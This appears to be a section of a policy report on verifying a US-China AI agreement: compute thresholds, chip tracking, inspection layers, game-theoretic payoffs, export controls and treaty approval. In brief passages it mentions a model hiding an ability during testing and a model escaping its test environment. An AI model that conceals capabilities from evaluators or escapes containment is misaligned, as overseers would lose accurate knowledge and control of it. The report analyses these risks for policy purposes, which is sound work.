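At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would therefore need:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the draft superintelligence treaty would allow, needs only about 290 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt per chip, and describes what sites of different sizes look like from outside.

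| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | A large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | Little to distinguish it from an ordinary commercial building |

Analysts recognise data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified such images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 chips, but they caution that this figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice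 if it were hidden.

Electricity records would be of limited use in identifying data centres, because cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants also draw a steady load day and night. By a 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 used more than 0.1 MW. Inspectors could perhaps visit every site above 10 MW. There are too many above 0.1 MW to visit them all, and inspectors would need local power companies' help to find them.

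A developer could also use fewer chips by training for longer. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year takes about 7,900 chips, too few for satellites to detect reliably. Satellite images could help enforce a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not on their own, and they would be almost no help with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Following the chips

Chips are easier to follow than buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend that governments track them from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Their simplest version has four steps:

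1. Owners declare how many AI chips they have and where.
2. Inspectors visit and check the serial numbers of a random sample.
3. Cameras and guarded exits make sure that the chips stay there.
4. Monitors at the factories add each new chip to the register.

Scher and Thiergart thought that governments with the political will could have a register and inspections working in less than a year, and joint monitoring of factory exits in less than two. Monitoring is easier because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-speed memory those chips need. But China also makes AI chips, so monitors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to TSMC's in Taiwan.

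Chips already sold are the bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips could carry out more than 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. The untraced chips are probably scattered among many owners, so a million is an upper limit on what one cheater could have.

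Chips could also report their own location, so inspectors would need to make fewer visits. A chip would answer signals from several servers around the world, and the time each answer took would show roughly how far the chip was from that server. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this technology was two to four years away, mainly because a government that extracted the secret key inside a chip could fake its answers.

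### Six layers of verification

A register shows where the chips are but not what they are used for. Baker and colleagues propose six *layers*, each a separate set of methods that could in principle carry out all four checks. If one layer failed, the others might still detect a violation. The table combines their assessment with the development times that Scher and Thiergart estimated for similar methods in November 2024.

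| Layer | How it works | Readiness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a signed record of its own work | 3–5 years for sufficiently secure new chips | Work on chips with security flaws |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips or out of the building | 2–5 years for advanced versions | Work on untapped machines; encrypted data without the key |
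| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the power used with the work declared, and repeat part of that work | 1–5 years for the repeat runs | Small jobs within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Under a year | Projects with few, loyal staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Under a year | People who lie well |
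| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use now | Well-kept secrets; other governments cannot easily confirm the findings |

The security features would reveal the most, because the chip itself would certify which program it ran on which data, but they are the hardest to trust. Chinese inspectors would have to rely on chips designed in America, and American inspectors on chips designed by Huawei. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Engineers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after manufacture, so governments might have to replace the chips. At $30,000 each, replacing 4 million would cost $120 billion.

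Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because engineers can add some to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent design. The device sits on the cables between a cluster and the outside world and computes a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passes. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints. Later they can pick some at random and ask the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data and fingerprints match. Optical splitters let the owner see everything the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust the other's processor.

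Random checks can be powerful even when inspectors see very little of the data. If a company has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks will catch at least one false record with a probability of:

1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

This holds however many records the company has. The device makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of the cluster by cable, but does not stop a company from doing that work inside it. Physical guards would still have to stop someone from carrying the results out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues give a specification and a cost estimate, not results from a working device. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

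Inspectors would use power meters to check whether a data centre's electricity use matched the work it declared. They would also rerun short, random sections of a declared training run on secure computers to check that the results matched. One difficulty is that chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A company may declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and inspectors would have to decide whether the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ was harmless repetition or a second, secret job.

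Methods that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a secret project of that kind would have many possible informants. Inspectors could hold regular private meetings with staff, and governments could offer whistleblowers rewards or asylum. But Baker and colleagues warn that developers will need fewer staff as AI takes over their work. Whistleblowers and interviews could therefore become less useful within a few years.

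India and other governments with less capacity to gather intelligence could rely partly on what the United States and China collect. Baker and colleagues point out that the two powers would each have their own reasons to watch the other closely. This would not help if they agreed to overlook each other's violations.

The development times in the table apply only if someone does the work, and in early 2025 most of the technical problems on Baker and colleagues' list were receiving little or no attention. One of the main grants they mention provided $4.1 million in 2024 for secure devices that would monitor or restrict chips. Some parts have been tried in practice, however. In a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute used security features already built into chips to test a model confidentially.

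Scher and Thiergart note that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read a company's code does not need a special chip to find out what the company is running. An agreement that started next year would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one that started in 2031.

### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

Hashes could also show whether a released model is the one that was tested. The evaluators would compute a hash of the model's parameters during testing, and the machines that later ran the model for customers would compute another. If the two matched, the model was the same. For an open-weight model, any government could download the file and compute the second hash itself. For a closed one, the inspectors would have to trust the company's machines, so the problem of secure chips would arise again.

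A second difficulty is that developers often adjust a model between the outside tests and its release. Even a small change produces a different hash, so if the hashes had to match, evaluators would have to repeat their tests after every change. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof record of changes, which could show that the released model differed only slightly from the tested one. The parties would have to agree on how much change to allow.

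Governments can also repeat some of the tests on the public version of a model and compare the results. This is inexpensive, but a dishonest company could try to recognise the testers and give them a safer version. None of these methods shows that the tests reveal what a model can do. A model may hide an ability during a test, or the evaluators may not know how to bring it out, so inspectors could confirm that a laboratory ran the agreed tests on the right model and still know little about how dangerous it is.

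### Whether a government reported an incident

In many incidents, the victim is best placed to reveal that a government failed to give warning. If an AI agent breaks into a Shanghai shipping firm, the firm may notice, and Chinese investigators can ask the US government why it gave no warning. They would still have to trace the attack to an American model and show that American officials knew about it.

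Other governments would probably learn of an accident contained within a laboratory only from the developer, a whistleblower or a spy, because it would harm no one outside. For example, a model might escape its test environment but be caught before it reached the internet. Scher and Thiergart suggest shared, anonymous reporting channels, which would help governments learn from such near misses but would not prove that every one had been reported.

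### Scattered training and better methods

A cheater might avoid large sites by spreading training over many small ones. Rahman (2026) simulated this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold this way, though at a higher cost. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller real training runs, so the exact costs are uncertain. Scattered training also needs more chips in total, which makes a chip register more useful against it. Rahman concludes that registers combined with whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could make such projects detectable again.

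Better training methods are a slower but more lasting problem. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, the run that takes 29,000 chips today would need:

- after one year: 29,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 9,700 chips
- after two years: 29,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 3,200 chips

After only a year, satellites might no longer reveal the site. The parties could lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction would add more small data centres for inspectors to find and visit. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips would remain feasible for longer than finding hidden sites.

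Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could keep any particular ability out of reach forever. It could instead give governments time by showing them what the newest models can do before many others can build models with the same abilities. A treaty could try to gain more time by restricting research, as the draft superintelligence treaty does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments might check compliance with such limits, and warns that others could misuse the methods or that evaders could learn from them.

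### Running a model

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, but running a model may take only a few. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They expect power meters and whistleblowers to miss much smaller jobs, which network taps or secure chips might catch.

Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to monitor a model in use is to keep all copies of its weights in a few well-guarded data centres and watch those closely. Security would have to prevent both outsiders and the developer's own staff from stealing a copy. This approach cannot work for open-weight models.

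Under a treaty, inspectors might instead need to check only that a data centre was running models and not training them. One option is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text answers to customers, but they make it hard to train a large model across groups. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could introduce this within a year, using existing equipment and without seeing any code. They warned that distributed training might defeat it, and Rahman's results suggest this is now a serious weakness. It is much easier to verify that chips are switched off, because a data centre without power can do no work.

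### Military sites and trade secrets

The compromise scope clause exempts models that armed forces use only for national security, which would leave a large gap if those forces had many chips. A party with 100,000 exempt chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days without an inspector seeing it. The parties could reduce the gap by declaring how many chips their armed forces received, without saying what the chips were for. Scher and Thiergart also advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspecting one does not expose the other.

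The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be even harder to check. An inspector might see a weapon that required an officer's approval, but its owners could remove that step with a software update the next day.

Companies worry most about their model weights and training methods, which a thief could use at once. Baker and colleagues suggest examining them in a secure facility. The inspectors provide and protect the computers, so they can trust the results. The owner controls everything that leaves the building, so the inspectors can take away little more than a yes or no on whether the company complied.

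Such a short answer protects secrets but may not settle a dispute. If the result was unclear, the inspectors could ask for an explanation, then investigate one site more closely, then ask to see more of the data. In an extreme case, they could require the company to switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Each step would burden the company more, and a rival government might raise false suspicions to gain information or cause a delay.

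### Who would admit inspectors

The evidence on this is thin for all four parties, and most of it is indirect.

The Trump administration accepts some outside checks at home. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But American companies agreeing to admit auditors is very different from Chinese officials having a right to enter, which the administration would probably refuse because it opposes global governance.

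China already admits international inspectors to chemical plants, but its multilateral proposals on AI leave verification to each country. Chinese scholars have shown more interest, and several worked with Western colleagues on *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which argues that verification could expand the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate. Their collaboration suggests that experts on both sides can discuss the subject, but it is little evidence of whether Beijing would admit inspectors to an AI laboratory.

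The EU looks the most willing to accept inspections. Its AI Office can already evaluate models sold in Europe, and von der Leyen signed the Call for Control, which raised the idea of international verification. But the EU has little frontier training for foreigners to inspect, and member states would decide on access to their own military sites. India did not sign the Call when it was published and has stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would probably reject inspections by the United States and China unless its own officials could inspect sites in both countries.

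### Clauses that need little checking

Compliance with several clauses in the previous section could be checked without inspectors. Anyone can read a published safety plan or look for a hidden mark in a video. A country that is due training or computing time will know whether it has received them. Joint work on technical standards is visible to all the participants.

Incident warnings need some checking, but a government can benefit from them even if it suspects that it is not getting all of them. They also avoid the dispute over who may have which chips. When Bessent proposed the alert system to China in September, he left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). A chip register could hardly avoid that dispute, since it would show Washington exactly which chips China had obtained.

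A duty to test models would be moderately hard to check. Baker and colleagues point out that a rule requiring a company to do something needs fewer checks than a rule forbidding it, because inspectors only have to confirm the work the company declares. A company could still hide a model by not declaring it, especially one it used only internally.

A limit on training compute needs the most verification. Before relying on such a limit, any party would want a register of chips, inspectors in the declared data centres and a serious search for hidden ones.

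## Whether the rivals would gain by keeping an agreement

Inspectors need to catch only enough violations that a government expects to do worse by cheating than by complying. The number depends on how much each government thinks a secret lead in AI would be worth.

### A table of payoffs

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit the training of their most capable models. Each government either complies or secretly breaks the limit. The table lists invented values of each outcome for the two countries, with the American value first.

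| | China complies | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **US complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both governments prefer mutual restraint, which gives each a payoff of 3, to a race, which gives each 1. But each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If the other complies, cheating raises its payoff from 3 to 5, and if the other cheats, from 0 to 1. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, so without inspections both countries would race.

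Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheater with probability *p*, and that the other country then starts racing too. A cheater gets 1 if caught and 5 if not, so cheating is worth 5 − 4*p* on average. Complying is worth 3, which is at least as good when:

*p* ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 1/2

The cheater's prize may be smaller than 5, because a country that wins the race could lose control of what it has built. If the prize is only 3.5, the figure falls to:

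(3.5 − 3) ÷ (3.5 − 1) = 1/5

In an earlier example, inspectors had a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. That chance would be too low to deter a government that valued cheating at 5, but high enough to deter one that valued it at 3.5. A government that fears advanced AI places less value on cheating, so weaker inspections can hold it to an agreement.

If the prize fell to 2, neither country would want to cheat on a partner it trusted. Each would still race if it thought the other probably would, since complying alone earns nothing. With these numbers, a government should comply if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to comply. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma of this kind. Inspections would then serve mainly to reassure each side that the other was complying.

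### What the table leaves out

The table covers only one round. If countries faced the same choice each year and inspectors always discovered a violation after a year, a cheater would get 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three years, while two complying countries would get 9 each. Repetition normally makes agreements easier to keep, but it would not help if a year's secret lead permanently decided the contest.

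False alarms make agreements harder to keep. If inspectors wrongly accused a complying country 20% of the time, and the agreement then collapsed, the value of complying would fall to 2.6. To deter cheating, inspectors would then need a 60% chance of catching a real cheater, up from 50%.

Inspections also cost money and can expose secrets. If both countries face these drawbacks whether or not they cheat, cheating becomes no more attractive, but the agreement may not be worth joining. *The Manhattan Trap* cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who think arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can reveal information that a rival could use in a war.

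The table also treats each country as a single decision-maker and leaves out everyone else. A company might cheat without its government's knowledge, and a third country might catch up while the two leaders held back.

Negotiators can change some of the payoffs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. A treaty that requires warnings about accidents does well by this test, because a government gains little by withholding a warning. A limit on training compute does much worse, because breaking it first would improve a government's chance of winning by much more.

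### How long the other side has to respond

Catching a cheater is useful only if the other country can still catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studied this with a table of the same form. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, cheating alone 3.2, mutual racing 1.0 and being cheated 0.6, so the necessary detection rate is:

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

Gan, an economist, derived these values by assuming that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. The values also depend on how much each country cares about survival and control over AI, and Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for choosing those numbers.

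In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a follower that cheated after one year could catch up in 8.6 months, and one that cheated after two years could catch up in 5.7 months.

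Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on, which makes monitoring more expensive. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The draft superintelligence treaty described earlier would let its council cap chip production, which could slow this rise in cost.

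A detection rate of 32% also means that 68% of attempts to cheat would go undetected. That rate would deter a government that calculated as Gan assumes, but it would give little protection against one that was reckless or misjudged the odds. Even with good monitoring, mutual racing remains a stable outcome in Gan's model, because neither country has a reason to stop if it expects the other to race.

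### How dangerous each side thinks the race is

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They found that pausing can be in each country's interest if losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning. In the model, both countries race when they are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear the technology. When one is clearly ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing to overtake it.

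Danger has a similar effect in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). They model two companies, but think the model might also apply to the US and China. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the companies get ahead of the safety research, they risk a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

Both companies race when the risk is low and slow down voluntarily when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Talks between governments would probably help most in this middle range. Slowing down is harder to sustain if a company can hide its newest models for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is another reason for an agreement to cover models that companies use only internally.

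Both papers assume that governments or companies care about their own gains and losses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic because it measures a country's security by its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If that multiple is one and the two countries are equally capable, each is as secure when both race as when both show restraint, so only certain detection could keep either from cheating. The US and China have shown that they care about more than their relative position, since both say they want to avoid AI accidents, but how much weight they give to each aim is unknown.

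### The American lead

The size of the gap between the United States and China depends on the measure. The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, but in May 2025 the United States had about five times China's computing power in GPU clusters. Gan assumes a six-month gap, which is within the range of four to eight months that the AI Futures Project proposed.

For Roussel and colleagues, a near tie is the worst starting point, and the comparison of models suggests that the US and China are close to one. The compute figures suggest instead that the US could pull away, which would give it less reason to sign. If American officials expected to win, they might value a race at 2.5 instead of 1, and the detection rate they would require of themselves to stay honest would rise to:

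(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 2.5) = 80%

China might have the opposite complaint, that an agreement would freeze it in second place. If it valued mutual restraint at 2 instead of 3, it would comply only if the chance of being caught was at least 75%. Both countries would still gain from an agreement in these examples, but by much less than in the original table.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence of how people behave when they fall behind. Participants played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved them forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

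The researchers expected a higher risk to make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also tended to make them take more risks, while being ahead made them more careful.

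Unlike governments, the players were individuals without advisers, playing for small stakes. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a loss of control over AI could harm both countries. Still, the finding about opponents suggests that, for an agreement, evidence of a rival's caution may matter as much as warnings about the danger.

### Chip controls on both sides

American export controls slow China down, which would give the United States longer to respond if China cheated on an agreement. In Gan's example, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But China has less to gain from an agreement that leaves the controls in place.

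Washington's rule on remote access, issued just before the Shenzhen summit, took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million on a US government scale that rates an Nvidia H100 at about 15,800, or roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take about ten years to carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule covers amounts of computing power far smaller than frontier training needs.

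Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences for the most advanced chips, because American officials think smugglers divert chips to China through those countries. Most buyers headquartered in the US are exempt. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes action against Chinese technology before meeting Xi, and that the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling.

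The Commerce Department's export control bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule (BIS, 2026). The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, so Secretary Bessent could offer to relax the controls in return for safety commitments.

China's commerce ministry responded that the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. The summit still went ahead two days later, and the leaders discussed AI. Both governments seem able to talk about AI safety during a dispute over chips, at least while the talks require little of them.

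China is preparing export controls of its own. On 16 October it published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export would require permission or be banned. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of them are in AI. The draft would ban the export of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. It would also restrict the export of some methods of designing advanced AI chips. The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

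The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public, including open-source releases. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a programming interface. Foreign evaluators could therefore still test many Chinese models. However, a developer might need a licence to send a restricted model to a foreign testing institute, so a treaty on testing would have to provide an exception.

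### Model theft and Taiwan

Accusations of theft make it harder to trust China's promises. In the spring, before the September complaint about distillation, a memo by Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*. If the accusations are true, a Chinese company could gain capability without a large training run that inspectors could find.

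They would also weaken one argument against slowing down. A follower that relies on copying needs the leader to keep producing things to copy. In Gan's example, copying accounts for about 81% of the follower's progress at first, but that share comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it for China.

A crisis over Taiwan could disrupt an agreement more suddenly. Xi warned Trump in May that mishandling Taiwan could create "an extremely dangerous situation", Axios reports. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a blockade or war would cut off supplies to American developers and end any cooperation on inspections. Each government would then have to consider how a pause in AI would affect its chances in a war, which would make cheating more attractive.

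### India and Pax Silica

India is not in the race, but it has sided with the United States in the contest over supplies. In November it joined the United States and other partners in the San Francisco Declaration, part of the US-led Pax Silica initiative. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes an effort to protect critical minerals, chip design and the energy networks that AI needs. Reducing reliance on a few concentrated markets suits India, which depends on foreign chips and has a long-running border dispute with China, including a 2020 clash that killed soldiers from both countries.

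The dispute gives India a strong reason to care whether China would keep an agreement, because a secret Chinese lead could have military uses. But India could not restart the race, the punishment the payoff table relies on, because it has no frontier developers. It would depend on the United States to respond.

The EU is also a member, so three of the four parties belong to an American initiative that excludes China. Chinese negotiators could reasonably expect to lose votes by three to one, including votes on test methods and thresholds, which the earlier compromise would let three parties change. India sometimes differs from Washington, as its support for the UN shows, but China would probably still insist on a veto.

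### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Some strategists think threats could replace a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals from Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025 and from the AI Futures Project in 2026, in which the US and China would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Neither country would need to sign anything or admit inspectors. Each would use its own intelligence services to watch the other, and would attack a project that seemed likely to give its rival control over the world.

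In the payoff table, sabotage makes the punishment worse. If a caught cheater got −1 instead of 1, the necessary detection rate would fall from one half to one third:

(5 − 3) ÷ (5 + 1) = 1/3

A threat to punish cheating works only if the cheated country would carry it out. That country has a reason to restart the race, which would leave it with 1 instead of 0. But if it attacked and retaliation left both countries at −1, it would have done better to accept being cheated, and the cheater would know this. Supporters of sabotage have to assume either that the attack would stay limited or that the cheated country feared superintelligence more than a war.

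Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites Peter Wildeford's critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but no single event marks when an AI project becomes intolerable. Governments might set that limit in different places, so one could attack when another thought itself safe. An attack might also fail, because a cyberattack can delay a training run without erasing the model, and a developer can keep copies elsewhere or spread its work over many sites. As Gan notes, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that technological advances can make deterrence temporary.

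Threats of sabotage could also damage a treaty. An attacker could use the same register of chips that inspectors use to locate data centres. A government that expected an attack would hide or fortify its data centres, which would make it harder for inspectors to tell defence from cheating. The draft superintelligence treaty has this weakness because it combines registers with a right to attack.

### Forecasts of an agreement

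Most predictions of a US-China agreement don't include numbers. Analysts who spoke to ABC News on 29 September 2026, just after Xi's visit to Washington, thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. They thought modest steps were possible and could lead to closer diplomatic ties as AI came into wider use. None gave a probability or a date.

The AI Futures Project's scenario of a US-China deal in 2029 is a recommendation to governments, not a forecast. The deal includes a five-year pause from 2035, when AI in the scenario matches the best human experts. Gan's example agreement would hold for only 19 months. To last five years, a real agreement would need cheaper monitoring, limits on new chips or a greater shared fear of AI.

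Roussel and colleagues think fear is growing. They point to expert warnings, incidents of unpredictable AI behaviour and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. They consider the conditions for a moratorium limited but improving. Their evidence comes mainly from Western experts and the American public, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders see the danger.

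An accident that harmed both the United States and China would probably make an agreement more likely, since each government would learn that the other had reason to be afraid. Proof that China had broken an existing promise on AI, or a crisis over Taiwan, would make an agreement less likely. The effect of a Chinese breakthrough in chips is harder to predict. The United States would have less hope of winning a race outright and so more reason to negotiate, but it would have less time to respond if China cheated.

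## Who would resist, and who would have to approve

An AI agreement can benefit a country but hurt some of its companies, soldiers or officials. Their ability to stop it depends largely on who has to approve it. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. In the EU, the European Parliament and most national governments have to consent, and on some subjects every member state must. In China and India a few leaders decide, so opponents have to persuade them in private.

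Most of these groups would object to particular clauses rather than to any treaty at all. A limit on training compute would hurt nearly all of them, but few would lose much from a duty to warn other countries about accidents.

### How the United States would approve an agreement

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the Senate votes on a *resolution of ratification* rather than on the treaty itself. The resolution gives the Senate's consent and allows the president to ratify the treaty. The Constitution requires the support of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The Democrats won the Senate in November but would still need many Republican votes.

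Senators can also weaken a treaty without defeating it. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, explains that the Senate can attach conditions, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty. If a condition changes what the United States has to do, the other parties must accept it too. Adding a condition takes only a simple majority. For example, 51 senators could add a condition exempting open-weight models, and China would then have to decide whether it still wanted the treaty.

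The House of Representatives matters as well, because many treaty clauses bind the United States internationally but American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law. A duty on companies to test their models would almost certainly be such a clause. The United States could ratify the treaty and then break it because the House had refused to pass the law.

A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote with an *executive agreement*, which also binds the country under international law. As Mulligan notes, the United States makes most of its international commitments without such a vote.

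| Form | Approval needed | Hold on a later president |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Uncertain; presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate |
| Executive agreement with Congress | A majority in both houses | Any law that carries it out stays until Congress repeals it |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Weak; a successor can normally drop it |
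| Political commitment | The president or other officials | None in law |

Even Senate consent does not guarantee that a treaty will last, because the Constitution "is silent as to how treaties may be terminated", according to a congressional report quoted in *Withdrawal from International Agreements, & More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2017). Agreements made without Senate consent are even more fragile. *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan, 2018) discusses two recent cases, the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal. President Obama joined both without a Senate vote, and President Trump left both. An executive agreement on AI signed in 2027 might last only until the next president takes office in January 2029.

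### American AI developers

In public, the leading American developers support more international rules than their government does. On 12 September, Sam Altman said it would be "a wonderful accomplishment" if just the United States and China agreed on shared standards and testing (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). Nine days later, OpenAI published proposals for international standards (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). It wanted the United States to lead the work, which would cover AI that improves itself (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*).

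Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

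Altman was more guarded in private. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) relays a report in The Information, which cites two people who knew what he had told staff in October. He preferred a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency to a merger of the leading laboratories, and he rejected the idea of one company growing strong enough to stop the others. But he said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while it waited for everyone to agree. The account is second-hand but fits his public position. OpenAI would accept a limit that also bound its rivals, but would not limit itself first.

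Anthropic could support a treaty's testing clauses, but it would probably fight any clause that gave China better chips, the concession China is most likely to want in return. The company wants testing, outside evaluators and coordination with China, and Amodei welcomed the new incident hotline in his November essay. But Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI.

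Nvidia's interests are nearly the reverse. It would gain from a deal that reopened the Chinese market and lose from a register of chips or a cap on output. Semafor reported in 2025 that Anthropic's support for stronger chip controls set it apart from Nvidia and Microsoft.

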